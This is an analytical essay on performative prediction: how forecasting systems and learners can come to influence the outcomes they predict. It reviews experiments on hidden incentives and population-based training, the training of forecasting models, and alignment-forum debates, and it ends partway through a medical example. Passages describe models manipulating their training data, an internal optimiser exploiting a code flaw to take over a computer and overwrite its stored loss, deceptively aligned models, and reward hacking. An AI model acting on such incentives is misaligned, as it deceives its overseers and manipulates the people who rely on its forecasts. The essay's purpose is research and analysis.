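The same process is easy to calculate for a forecaster that mixes two rules and weights each by how well it has predicted so far, as a Bayesian would. Suppose questions come in pairs, and the first event in each pair has a 50% chance whatever the forecast. A manipulative rule gives that event an 80% chance, and a parasitic rule gives it 50%. If the published forecast is above 70%, the second question becomes easy, and both rules do equally well on it. The parasitic rule's weight relative to the manipulative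 rule's then typically grows by a quarter with each pair. Even if the parasitic rule starts with only 1% of the weight, it has a third after about 18 pairs. The published forecast then falls below 70%, and the second questions stop being easy.

The formula for spillovers in a neural network supports the same conclusion, because it contains no term that credits the March answer for making the June question easier.

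Demski allows for an exception. The parts of the network that manipulate the data might also exploit the result, and then the June update would strengthen both behaviours. He considers this situation fragile, since any other part that can give the easy answer will receive some of the credit. The argument is plausible because a large network has many such parts, but he offers it as a rough intuition, not a proof. He also excludes the case where training has produced an internal optimiser, a trained model that itself searches for outputs that serve some goal, because all the credit might then go to that one structure.

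In reinforcement learning with a discount factor above zero, the choice made in March is credited directly with part of the June reward. A free-riding policy that chose differently in March would have faced the harder question in June, so it can't get the benefit without giving something up in March.

### Revealing a hidden incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners exploit their influence on later data. They call a change in the data caused by the learner's own behaviour "auto-induced distributional shift". They call an incentive hidden if a learner doesn't act on it, even though doing so would improve performance. Their main finding is that adding an outer loop, a process that selects among whole learners, can expose a hidden incentive without changing the loss or the reward.

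Most of their experiments used population-based training as the outer loop. This method trains many learners in parallel and ranks them at regular intervals. It then replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Because it copies the learners' parameters as well as their settings, it has more control than most outer loops.

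In the supervised test, the learner has no inputs and makes two predictions at every step. Both targets are random numbers with a mean of zero. The second target always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², but this drops to zero on the step after the learner predicts a value above 0.5 for the second target.

The best prediction for each target considered alone is zero. Raising the second prediction to just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to its expected squared error and removes σ² from the next expected squared error on the first target. Manipulation therefore reduces total expected loss when σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1, for example, the expected loss per step falls from 2 to about 1.25.

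Plain gradient descent passed this test, as expected from Demski's argument. Each update moves the second prediction toward a target that averages zero. The benefit appears in the loss on the other target, which contributes no gradient to the second prediction. Learners often failed when trained with population-based training and a large population.

A plausible mechanism starts with noise in ordinary training. If each update moves a prediction a fifth of the way to its target, the second prediction varies around zero with a standard deviation of one third, so it exceeds 0.5 about 7% of the time. Learners with such a high second prediction have an easier first target and a lower total loss, so the outer loop copies them, along with that prediction. Krueger and colleagues found more failures when the outer loop acted at shorter intervals, which gives it more chances to influence the population,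 and when there were more learners, which makes exceptional ones more likely.

**The prisoner's dilemma test.** In their reinforcement learning test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the agent's reward by 1/2 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should consider only the current round and defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it means the agent is acting on an incentive the developer meant to exclude.

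Agents trained with a policy gradient alone almost always learned to defect, but those trained with population-based training and large populations often cooperated. One of the two reasons Krueger and colleagues suggest is that an outer loop can reward results over a longer period than the learner inside it considers. To check this, they replaced population-based training with an outer policy gradient that maximised total reward over a set number of rounds. Cooperation appeared only when that number was greater than one.

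But population-based training led to cooperation even at an interval of one round. The other reason they propose is that an agent's actions are correlated across rounds. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to be in the row of the table with higher rewards. In an example with five cooperating agents, one switches to defection and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it. In the next round that agent earns −1/2, less than the agents that still cooperate, so defection has trouble spreading.

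Krueger and colleagues then showed that a correlation of this kind can produce cooperation without an outer loop. They used Q-learning with a discount factor of zero, which estimates the average immediate reward of each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But the agent tends to repeat its last action, so defection mostly follows defection and earns −1/2, while cooperation mostly follows cooperation and earns 0. The two estimates can therefore stay close.

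In 3 of the 5 runs that the paper shows in detail, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. In the full set of 30 runs, 10 failed, and failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. They occurred only when the agent started in the higher-reward row with an artificial memory of a low-reward defection. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it isn't evidence that ordinary Q-learning fails often.

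### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called context swapping. The developer runs several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. If a learner accepts a loss now to make the next step easier, the benefit goes to the next learner to use that copy. If there are more learners than steps between selections, the outer loop compares the learners' results before any of them returns to a copy it has prepared.

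In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also prevented all the Q-learning failures.

It did not work in their third experiment, a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, a small neural network chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something. Users become more interested in the topic of the top article, and their loyalty to the site changes depending on how much they like that article. The network trains on the clicks by ordinary supervised learning. The audience therefore changes whether or not any outer loop selects for those changes.

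In 20 matched pairs of runs, population-based training made the network accurate sooner. The audience and its interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user.

A more accurate recommender might change its audience more for reasons unrelated to selection, so Krueger and colleagues also compared networks at the same level of accuracy. Networks trained with the outer loop caused larger changes than the others above 60% accuracy and smaller changes below it. The researchers interpret this to mean that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive that the outer loop reveals.

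The results held only when the types of user were about equally common at the start and the audience changed faster than individual interests. In the main runs, the rate of audience change was set to ten times the rate for interests. Krueger and colleagues call the simulation "extremely crude". It is evidence that selection can amplify such changes, but weaker evidence of how much it does so on a real site.

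Context swapping had no noticeable effect on these changes when the outer loop was running, and without the outer loop it mainly made learning harder. The copies of the site start with the same users but diverge, so the best recommendations differ between copies, and a network that moves between them has to serve them all. A company that rotated models between countries or groups of long-standing customers would face the same difficulty.

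An outer loop can select among learning algorithms instead of copying parameters. Treutlein and Hudson consider a search that scores each algorithm by its total loss over an episode, and they expect it to select algorithms that take their own influence into account. A company that tries several learning rates on live traffic and keeps the one with the best monthly accuracy is running a weak version of this search. The company's search can't select a manipulative forecast directly, but it can favour settings that tend to produce one.

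### Past questions and live users

Reinforcement learning can reward a system for influencing outcomes only if the system can influence them during training. A system trained on past questions can't, because the answer to the current question and everything later in the dataset are already fixed. A proper scoring rule then rewards honest forecasts under any training method that uses it.

| Training method | Credit for changing the forecast's own outcome | Credit for changing later outcomes |
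|---|---|---|
| Supervised or reinforcement learning on recorded outcomes | None | None |
| Supervised learning on live outcomes | None | Very little |
| Reinforcement learning on live outcomes, each forecast scored separately | Usually | Usually none |
| Reinforcement learning on live outcomes, scores added up over time | Usually | Yes |
| Outer loop that compares learners in live use | Yes | Yes, if the effects appear before the comparison |

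Developers of forecasting models have mostly used recorded outcomes. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and later added 100,000 synthetic ones. The reward was the negative of the squared error. They call the training online because the model saw each question once, in date order, but the answers already existed. On 1,265 later questions, an ensemble of seven forecasts had an average squared error of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market's prices.

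Simulated one-share bets at the recorded market price plus one cent earned the model $52 and o1 $39. These bets didn't move prices, but a large enough trader in a real market would, and anyone who treats those prices as forecasts would see the change.

This training did produce exaggerated forecasts, but not because the model was influencing outcomes. With standard GRPO and no safeguards, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. GRPO divides each score by the spread of scores within its group, which makes rare large errors count for less. When Turtel and colleagues removed that division, the share of forecasts in those ranges fell to 7.9%. A developer who finds that a live forecaster exaggerates would have to rule out causes like this before concluding that it has learned to influence outcomes.

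Adding up scores over time doesn't change the best forecast on recorded questions either. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains a forecasting agent to maximise its total reward over several forecast dates, and proves, under stated assumptions, that the best policy for this total is also the best forecasting policy. Under that policy, the agent reports on each date the probability supported by the material available by then.

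A reward that works well on past questions could have different effects in live use. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains a model with 8 billion parameters on about 50,000 open-ended questions, using a reward that combines a squared-error score with a bonus for correct answers. The bonus improved accuracy, because squared error alone gives the model little incentive to guess on hard questions. But if people acted on the model's answers, the same bonus would directly reward it for answers that came true because it gave them.

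In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to forecast events that hadn't happened yet. Every evening, their system collects about 500 questions that should have answers the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. A model searches the web and estimates a probability. A day later, the software looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards and updates the model. About 36% of questions had no retrievable answer by then, and the software discarded them. Over eight days of training, the forecasts of three small models became more accurate and better calibrated.

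The outcomes are live, but the forecasts have almost no chance to affect them. The software stores the forecasts for training, and nothing in the procedure passes them to people who could act on them. No forecast could change the weather in Dallas in any case. Each question also has its own reward, so a forecast gets no credit for making the next day's questions easier. Even if Han and colleagues published the forecasts, their use of GRPO with four answers per question would cancel most of the credit for moving a shared outcome. Their discussion of limitations covers access to betting odds and delayed answers, but not forecasts that change events. That omission is reasonable for this set-up, but the same training loop could behave differently if it were used for a widely read forecasting service and had a separate baseline.

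A system with live users can influence both its immediate reward and its later ones. When a recommender is rewarded for clicks, its choice of article affects whether the user clicks. If the reward is total clicks over a month, the system can also be rewarded for changing what the user will want to read next week, or for driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues note that the same can happen whenever training relies on human feedback, because a system can improve its ratings by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. A chat model that learns from the ratings of returning users could do this. A model trained on a fixed file of past ratings couldn't change the preferences behind them, although it could still learn to exploit mistakes in the file.

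### Agents, bandits and copies

Butlin argues that reinforcement learning, unlike supervised learning, can turn a system into an agent. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory, in which a system acts if it has learned to produce an output in response to an internal state, partly because that state correlates with some feature of the world. Butlin objects that this theory would count AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, as an agent, since it has learned to answer "panda" when in a state that correlates with pictures of pandas.

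He therefore adds the condition that the learning process must respond to how outputs change later inputs and must promote good results over a whole episode of interaction. A system that learned to play Atari games by Q-learning meets this condition, because it makes moves that earn nothing at the time but lead to positions where it can score. Language models trained only to predict the next word don't meet it, since their outputs during training don't affect their inputs. Bandit learners, which choose repeatedly among options with unknown rewards in a situation that never changes, generally don't meet it either.

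Whether a system is an agent in this sense doesn't determine whether it will exploit its influence. A forecaster is a bandit learner if it receives a separate score for each public forecast and its circumstances stay the same. Butlin wouldn't normally count it as an agent, but a policy gradient would lead it toward the performative optimum. The models in *FutureWorld* come closer to meeting his definition because their searches determine what they read next, but they can't affect the events they forecast.

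Population-based training is harder to classify. The learners in the supervised test are not agents when they train alone, but with the outer loop, part of the process responds to results that depend on their earlier outputs. Butlin accepts Monte Carlo control as sufficient for agency even though it doesn't represent which situations follow from which actions, so he might have to count some of these learners as agents too.

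Butlin also holds that agency depends on a system's history, not only on its current behaviour. A system might learn by reinforcement to issue forecasts that frighten depositors, and a developer might then use supervised learning to train a second system to copy those forecasts. On Butlin's account the copy would not be an agent, but depositors who read its forecasts could still start a bank run.

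## Whether a trained predictor can come to steer outcomes itself

A training method determines which answers get strengthened but not how the model computes them, so two models can give the same forecast for every case in the training data by different calculations. One might estimate what usually followed in similar cases. The other might be an internal optimiser (AI safety researchers often say "mesa-optimizer"), which searches for outputs that serve some goal and forecasts accurately only because accuracy currently serves that goal. Much of the debate about whether training on prediction alone could produce such a model took place in a few online discussions in 2019, and it relies more on arguments and small examples than on measurements.

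### One structure that collects the credit

Demski's argument that supervised training discourages manipulation depends on free riders, which are other parts of the network that share the credit for an easy question without having sacrificed anything to make it easy. In *Partial Agency* he allows that an internal optimiser might avoid this problem. Few other parts would know enough to exploit its strategy, so the updates would all strengthen one structure.

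In the newspaper example, an alarming forecast worsens the predictor's score by 0.05 in March and improves it by 0.15 in June. If ten parts of the network shared credit for the June improvement equally, the part that produced the alarming forecast would get 0.015, which is too little to offset the 0.05 loss in March. A single structure that made both forecasts would get credit for the full 0.15.

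This accounting is imprecise, though, because the June update doesn't credit the March forecast. It changes the March answer only if the two cases share parameters, and then it can move the answer in either direction. Concentrating the credit may help a manipulative structure persist, but it doesn't specifically train the structure to raise alarms.

Demski also warned against equating internal optimisation with manipulation of the training data. An internal optimiser could have long-term goals and still answer each training question on its merits, or it could have short-term goals that have little to do with accuracy. Neither kind needs an opportunity to influence its training data.

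### A goal about the stored loss

Wei Dai made the worry more specific in the comments on *Partial Agency*. During training, the computer stores the loss and the correct answer (the label) in memory. Dai imagined an internal optimiser that aims to make the number in the loss's memory location low, or to make its output match the stored label. It would answer a very diverse set of questions well, since a good answer is normally the easiest way to get a low loss. Once it had a good enough model of the world, it might instead output a string that exploits a flaw in the code that processes its answers, letting it take over the computer and overwrite the loss or the label.

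Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that he would be very surprised if this happened. He expects training to produce goals that are simple, fast to compute and easy to specify in terms of the model's inputs. He gave the example of evolution, which selects animals that spread their DNA. An animal can avoid pain without knowing any genetics, but it would need a complex model of the world to represent the spread of its DNA as a goal. A goal about a memory location would likewise require a model of the computer. Hubinger made an exception for deceptively aligned models, which behave well during training because doing so serves a different goal later.

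Dai answered that the simpler goals wouldn't score as well if the training data were diverse enough, so further training might eventually produce the goal about memory, given enough computing power. He thought it quite plausible that a deceptively aligned model would appear first.

His answer depends on cases in which the two goals lead to different outputs. Mistaken labels don't provide such cases. A model that predicts the labels, mistakes included, has a lower loss than one that predicts the truth, but it can learn which mistakes labellers tend to make without representing the computer's memory at all. Predicting the label and matching its stored copy require the same output, so the more complicated goal can't achieve a lower loss unless a model tampers with the memory during training. Hubinger seems to have the better argument on this point, at least for models that have had no chance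 to tamper.

A third commenter described how a goal might shift without any pressure from the loss. The model starts with the intended goal of accurate answers. As it learns about itself, it forms a second concept, the value stored in memory, and learns that the two always match. Whatever marks accurate answers as the goal might then attach partly or wholly to the stored value. This could happen after training, in a model that keeps learning while people use it. The commenter conceded that the outcome probably depends on details of how the system works. The scenario also requires the model to store its goal as something like a movable label.

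Simplicity can also favour dangerous models. Hubinger argued that a model that pursues its goal by every available route may be simpler than one that leaves some routes unused. Demski agreed but suggested treating the long run separately. Manipulative models may be common at first because they are simple, but they eventually lose if the updates penalise manipulation.

### Three forecasters with the same record

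Suppose the newspaper's records come from years when nobody published forecasts, and 30% of the banks in some category had runs. Three quite different forecasters could fit those records equally well:

- A naive forecaster ignores its own influence.
- A consistent forecaster starts from the records, works out how readers would respond to that forecast, adjusts it, and repeats this until the forecast would be right once announced.
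- A selective forecaster works out every forecast that would be right once announced, and picks the one that best serves some goal.

All three predict 30% for the old cases, but their forecasts differ when the newspaper publishes them, as the bank-run function from the beginning shows.

| Forecaster | Announces | Chance of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 30% | 24.6% |
| Consistent | 10% | 10% |
| Selective, with a goal that bank runs serve | 90% | 90% |

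Retraining on live outcomes would gradually lower the naive forecaster's prediction to 10%. It wouldn't correct the selective forecaster, because 90% is also a fixed point. The expected loss is 0.09 at both points, so a developer who checked only accuracy or loss couldn't tell a consistent forecaster from a selective one.

A developer could tell the two forecasters apart by changing the records. If 65% of the banks in the old data had runs, the consistent forecaster would end at 90%, because 65% is above the dividing line of 60%. The selective forecaster would announce 90% with either set of records. This test works only if the developer can train or question the system under several histories.

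Treutlein and Hudson distinguish a predictor that optimises only its report from one that optimises its report and the report's effect together. The loss minimiser in the bank example, which announces 100% and brings about a run 94.6% of the time, is the second kind. Its error is 5.4 percentage points, the same as the naive forecaster's, so a developer couldn't tell from the size of the error which of the two they had trained.

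Demski points out that a system whose goal is restricted to the current question can still choose strategically among self-fulfilling forecasts, because the benefit arrives on the same question. Hubinger therefore wants a stronger property, that the system's goal depends on the output itself and not on its effects. A model with that property could still make self-fulfilling predictions, but he isn't very concerned about them as long as nothing adversarial selects which one comes true. One reply was that scoring each output by its expected results turns any goal about the world into a goal about outputs. Hubinger accepted this, so the restriction has to apply to how the model evaluates its outputs, which is hard to check from outside.

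### Choosing a word for what comes after it

Steven Byrnes argued in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019) that a predictor could start to manipulate its inputs even if the training method is fixed and rewards only correct predictions. In self-supervised learning, a system learns to fill in hidden parts of a file, as a language model does when it predicts the next word. The files are normally fixed in advance, but Byrnes considered an interactive environment, where the system's outputs affect its later inputs.

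In Byrnes's main example, researchers ask a system to complete a sentence naming a promising material for solar cells, then train it on journal articles about whatever material it names. Predicting one word often requires looking further ahead, since whether "I bought" continues with "a" or "an" depends on the word after that. Byrnes supposed that the system compares several longer continuations and picks the most coherent one. If articles about pyrite tend to be confusing and articles about hematite tend to be clear, the system might answer "hematite" because the articles that follow would be clearer.

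A commenter called interstice objected that a system with consistent probabilities wouldn't do this. Suppose the system gives pyrite 60% and hematite 40%, and the most likely single article has a probability of 1 in 10,000 after pyrite and 1 in 100 after hematite. A system that looks for the most likely combination of answer and article will choose hematite, because its best combination is about 67 times as likely as pyrite's. But the probabilities of all the articles that could follow pyrite add up to one, so the total for pyrite is still 60%. A system that draws its answer at random from its own probabilities, one word at a time, will name pyrite 60% of the time however confusing the literature is.

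Byrnes agreed that the manipulative choice is illogical, but he expected practical systems to use shortcuts that have this kind of bias. If a system believes that x (the answer "pyrite") is likely and y (the confusing article) is unlikely, and then learns that x reliably causes y, it has to revise one of those beliefs. It should become more confident of y, but it might wrongly become less confident of x. He noted that people make the same mistake when they reject a premise because they dislike what follows from it.

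His other example involves accidental influence. A system is completing a sentence about a new EU law, and it has come to predict that if it outputs a plea for help that asks for zeros as input, someone will give it a long string of zeros. The plea is an unlikely continuation, but the zeros after it would be very easy to predict. Suppose "corn" has a 1% chance of being the next word and each of the ten words after it has a 10% chance, for a combined probability of one in a trillion. If the plea has a one in a billion chance and each of ten zeros has a 99% chance, that sequence is about 900 times as likely as the one with "corn". A system that searched for the most likely long sequence would therefore print the plea, while one that sampled each word according to its probability would print it about once in a billion attempts.

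The commenter also argued that training updates would make the plea, and any reasoning that leads to it, less likely, because the plea lowers accuracy at the point where it appears and the easier predictions afterwards do not offset this. Byrnes answered that the behaviour could arise as a side effect. Training rewards a general habit of looking for patterns that bear on the upcoming data, and a capable system with that habit might discover facts about itself and about what its outputs cause.

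The two sides are partly discussing different stages, training and text generation. The commenter is right that training doesn't favour the plea as such. But whether a trained system prints it also depends on how the developer generates text from the model, and a search for likely long sequences can favour outputs that training never encouraged. Byrnes asked his readers to test whether Transformers, the standard design for language models, behave this way and under what conditions.

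### A predictor with no special knowledge of itself

In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), John Maxwell argued that a predictor wouldn't look for self-fulfilling forecasts by default. He was responding to a short story by Demski about a machine called Predict-O-Matic. Maxwell's version is a "dualist" because it treats itself like any other object. Its model of the world may include a Predict-O-Matic that makes good predictions, but nothing in it identifies that machine as itself. Maxwell offered $100 to the first commenter who could explain crisply how such a predictor might go wrong.

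If a question depends on Predict-O-Matic's own next forecast, Predict-O-Matic has to simulate itself, and each simulation has to contain another, without end. Maxwell thought a practical system would cut this off by using a rough description of the machine instead. He also argued that a predictor can't use its forecast as an input before it has finished making it. As a comparison, he described a stock analyst who thinks a share is overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realises that the column could make investors sell, and so looks for one that would still be true after people had read it. That check is an extra step, and fitting patterns to data does not require it.

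Hubinger disagreed, arguing that training tends to favour simple models. If the data contain enough information about the predictor, the model needs to represent how the predictor makes forecasts, and its own parameters already contain the machinery for making them. Using that machinery for both purposes is simpler than storing it twice. Maxwell replied that a model doesn't automatically know how it works, just as people don't understand neuroscience merely because they have brains. He added that a model would do terribly if someone hid some of its parameters and asked it to predict them from the rest. Hubinger accepted that example but thought it was irrelevant, because a model can predict its own outputs without understanding its parameters.

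Hubinger's argument makes it plausible that a large network could predict its own forecast. That ability is enough for a consistent forecaster, but a selective one must also have some basis for favoring one correct forecast over another, which shared machinery doesn't provide.

Lukas Finnveden argued in the same discussion that the answer depends on the training data. A predictor trained only on records it can't affect will probably end up as a dualist. If developers let it forecast the future and train it on what happens, he expected training to favour models that account for their own influence and find fixed points. The averaging update reaches a fixed point without accounting for that influence, but it needs repeated feedback in similar circumstances. If readers respond differently to each forecast, a model that can predict their response will become accurate sooner, so live training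 on varied questions does favour consistent forecasters.

Finnveden also asked Maxwell to consider an algorithm that changes its forecast randomly at every step, by an amount proportional to the gap between forecast and outcome. Finnveden expected this to find fixed points too, but it would instead find forecasts with low loss, which need not be fixed points. If the changes are small, the forecast moves slowly where the expected squared error is low, so it spends more time there. In the example with correct forecasts at 10%, 40% and 70%, it would spend about four times as long near 0%, a false forecast, as near 40%, a correct one.

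### Self-fulfilling forecasts without a search

Demski disagreed with Maxwell's assumption that a predictor won't make self-fulfilling forecasts unless it searches for them. Suppose someone often asks the machine what they will do next and tends to follow the answer. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and its forecasts become easier to follow. The person and the machine converge on a self-fulfilling pattern without either searching for it. If the machine learns to anticipate even part of this process, some of the convergence happens within its calculation, before it publishes a forecast. Demski therefore thought the line between searching for a self-fulfilling forecast (a fixed point) and drifting into one was blurry.

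Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, described a simple model of a predictor with no self-knowledge. The predictor uses Bayesian updating to estimate how often outcome A occurs instead of B, and assumes that its forecasts have no effect. Each round it announces A or B at random in proportion to its beliefs. If it announces A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it announces B, B always happens. Kosoy showed that the predictor eventually announces B every time. When it announces A with probability p, A happens with probability 0.99p, and the two probabilities are equal only when p is zero.

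The convergence is very slow. If the predictor initially treats all possible frequencies as equally likely and then counts outcomes, p falls roughly in proportion to the number of rounds raised to the power −0.01, so halving it takes about 10³⁰ times as many rounds. In any realistic run, chance results in the first few rounds would largely determine which outcome the predictor mostly announces, and its forecasts would keep that pattern going.

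Kosoy's other comment under Maxwell's post returns to the internal optimiser. Some of the hypotheses a Bayesian predictor considers might describe intelligent agents with goals of their own. Such a hypothesis would gain weight by predicting correctly, until the agent had enough influence to issue one forecast with irreversible consequences. The hypothesis would lose credibility if that forecast proved false, though possibly too late, and would gain more if the forecast fulfilled itself. This requires a predictor powerful enough to consider hypotheses that contain whole agents, and few of the systems in the performative prediction literature are nearly that powerful.

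A commenter, Bunthut, showed how a rough self-description could have a similar effect. Suppose the predictor believes that the metal box on the user's desk, which is actually the predictor, always gives the self-fulfilling forecast that leads to the most paperclips. The user asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. A low forecast would discourage the user from protecting the files and encourage them to buy paper, and therefore paperclips. The predictor concludes that the box will give the lowest forecast that would come true. Since that forecast will be correct once the box gives it, the predictor gives it too.

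This predictor's only goal is accuracy, not making paperclips, and its belief about the box is true because the predictor holds it. In the bank example, a predictor that believed the box always gives the most alarming correct forecast would announce 90%, and the bank runs that followed would confirm the belief. Bunthut's example answers Maxwell well because it needs no simulation within a simulation, though the odd belief must still come from somewhere, such as a series of early forecasts or something in the training text.

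There is some evidence that text can shape behaviour in this way. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a January 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment site, states its finding in its title. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* lists the post. The finding supports the idea that descriptions of a behaviour can help produce it, but it does not show a predictor choosing between correct forecasts.

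### Rewards for surprising competitors

A single predictor that minimises its own loss benefits when outcomes are easy to predict, but competition between predictors can reverse this. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens, so the price works as a forecast. A trader who knows that an event will happen makes an 11% profit by buying a one-dollar contract at 90 cents, but a 9,900% profit by buying it at one cent. Anyone who can cause events therefore earns the most by causing events that nobody else expects.

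*Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes a plan at the US defence research agency DARPA for a market in which people would have traded on questions such as a country's civil stability or whether the US military would withdraw from it. Some of the people best placed to forecast such events can also influence them. Press reports about the plan in July 2003 led to a political uproar.

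Parts of a neural network compete in a roughly similar way. The averaging update is proportional to the error, so a part that gave the right answer gains most when the network's forecast was wrong, and gains nothing when the forecast was already perfect. Demski conjectured that rewarding forecasters for reducing the error of a shared forecast amounts to rewarding them for creating information, which they could do by making the world more chaotic. He wondered whether, more generally, a process that rewards lowering some quantity by only one route, such as better forecasts, might end up rewarding attempts to raise it by another, such as changing events.

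A version of the traffic example shows when this can be profitable. The chance of a jam is 0.9 minus 0.8 times the announced chance, and the market's forecast is 50%, which is correct. Traders who change the forecast receive the resulting reduction in squared error, or pay the increase. Drivers act on the morning forecast, but trading continues until evening.

A trader pushes the morning forecast of a traffic jam down to 10%. More drivers take to the road in response, and the chance of a jam rises to 82%. The trader expects to lose 0.416 on this move. If the trader then moves the forecast to 82% before anyone else does, it expects to gain 0.518, for a total expected profit of 0.102. Without the manipulation there was nothing to gain, because the forecast was already right. If someone else corrects the forecast first, the trader is left with the expected loss of 0.416. That risk grows with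 the number of alert competitors, which is one reason to expect less manipulation in a market of many small traders.

The example also supports one of Demski's doubts about his own conjecture. The trader profits by making the outcome surprising to people who relied on the earlier forecast, but the chance of a jam has risen from 50% to 82%, which makes it easier to predict. Demski recognised that his argument shows an incentive to defeat current expectations, but doesn't directly show one to make events unpredictable for everyone. He thought that many rounds of this might still push in that direction, because each new expectation becomes the next one to defeat.

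Demski also doubted that the two routes are separate for a machine that influences the world only through its forecasts. Such a machine can't cause a jam by one means and predict it by another, because the forecast that sends drivers onto the road is also the one that is scored. The trader in the example avoided this constraint because the market let it revise its forecast after the drivers had acted. Demski called the conjecture speculative and said he didn't particularly trust any of the reasoning behind it.

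## What happened when systems were retrained on data they had influenced

Researchers have studied this kind of feedback in police patrols, medical decisions, models trained on their own output, and language models trained on text about AI. Very little of the evidence comes from real-world use. The policing study simulates patrols using Oakland crime records, and the medical study uses proofs and computed examples, with no patient data. The other two groups of studies train real models, but in the laboratory.

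### Police records that depend on patrols

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. The officers record the crimes they find, and the software trains on those records before its next prediction. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled this loop with an urn of coloured balls, a standard device in probability theory.

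In the simplest version, one officer covers two regions. Red balls in an urn stand for crimes recorded in region A, and black balls for crimes recorded in region B. Each day the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching region and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The department records no crimes in the other region that day.

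If crime is equally common in both regions, a system that learned the crime rates would split patrols evenly. The urn instead settles on a random split, with odds that depend only on the balls it held at the start. With one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. With 100 of each, region A ends up with between 43% and 57% of patrols about 95% of the time. If the department tossed a fair coin each day to choose the region, it could learn from its records that the rates are equal.

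Ensign and colleagues prove that when the rates differ in the urn model, the share of patrols going to the area with the higher rate tends to 100%. This happens even if the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. The extra patrols in B produce extra records, which attract more patrols.

This result describes the limit, which the urn approaches extremely slowly because it keeps every old record. Leaving chance aside, the ratio of A's records to B's halves only after B's records have grown about 2,000-fold. A department that allocated patrols in proportion to the latest period's records alone would approach the limit much faster. Each round would multiply the ratio of B's patrols to A's by 1.1, so B's share would rise from half to 91% after 24 rounds. The harm the loop does within a few years therefore depends heavily on how quickly the software discards old data.

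The standard theory of retraining doesn't directly cover the urn model, in which every earlier patrol affects the next one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that in the basic framework the environment has no memory and responds to each model as if it were the first.

**The Oakland simulations.** Ensign and colleagues then simulated drug policing in Oakland with data that Lum and Isaac had assembled in 2016. The two regions with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. Estimates of drug use implied 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so a department that matched patrols to crime would send 56.7% of them to the first region. Each ball in the simulated urn had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, to imitate the limited memory of PredPol, a commercial system. In the simulation, the share of patrols sent to the first region moved toward 100%.

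They also simulated PredPol's prediction method, retraining it every day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Across 300 one-year runs, the patrol shares varied widely and didn't converge on 56.7%.

Including crimes that residents report reduces the error, because in the model these reports arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, the formula for an urn without forgetting gives the first region about 60% of patrols, only three percentage points too many. Ensign and colleagues suspect that the result looks this good partly because they assumed that patrols don't affect reporting.

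Patrols in this model change how much crime the police see, but not how much occurs. The urn's updates don't involve comparing one allocation with another, so its behaviour fits the view that each update follows the observed outcome. But a system rewarded for every crime it discovered would also send all patrols to the first region, since an officer finds more crime there, so it's impossible to tell from the final allocation which kind of learning produced it.

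Ensign and colleagues tested a correction that cancels the effect of patrolling one region more often. If 90% of patrols go to one region, the department randomly discards 90% of the crimes they discover there before retraining, and 10% of those they discover in the other region. In the simulations, both the urn and PredPol then moved to around the correct share, although PredPol remained noisy. The correction wouldn't change the behaviour of a system rewarded for discoveries if the reward still counted the discarded ones.

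Ensign and colleagues write that feedback loops in predictive policing "have been empirically shown", but the evidence they cite is a simulation, by Lum and Isaac, of what PredPol would have done in Oakland. Their own simulations assume that officers discover crime in proportion to its true rate, which they consider favourable to the software. If officers record offences more readily in some neighbourhoods than in others, their correction may not recover the true rates.

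### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A hospital can harm patients by acting on a prediction model and then find that the model separates good outcomes from bad ones better than before. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows when this happens.

Their main example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to reserve it for the patients it expects to live longest. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit and keeps treating those who don't.

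Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with treatment and 30% without it.

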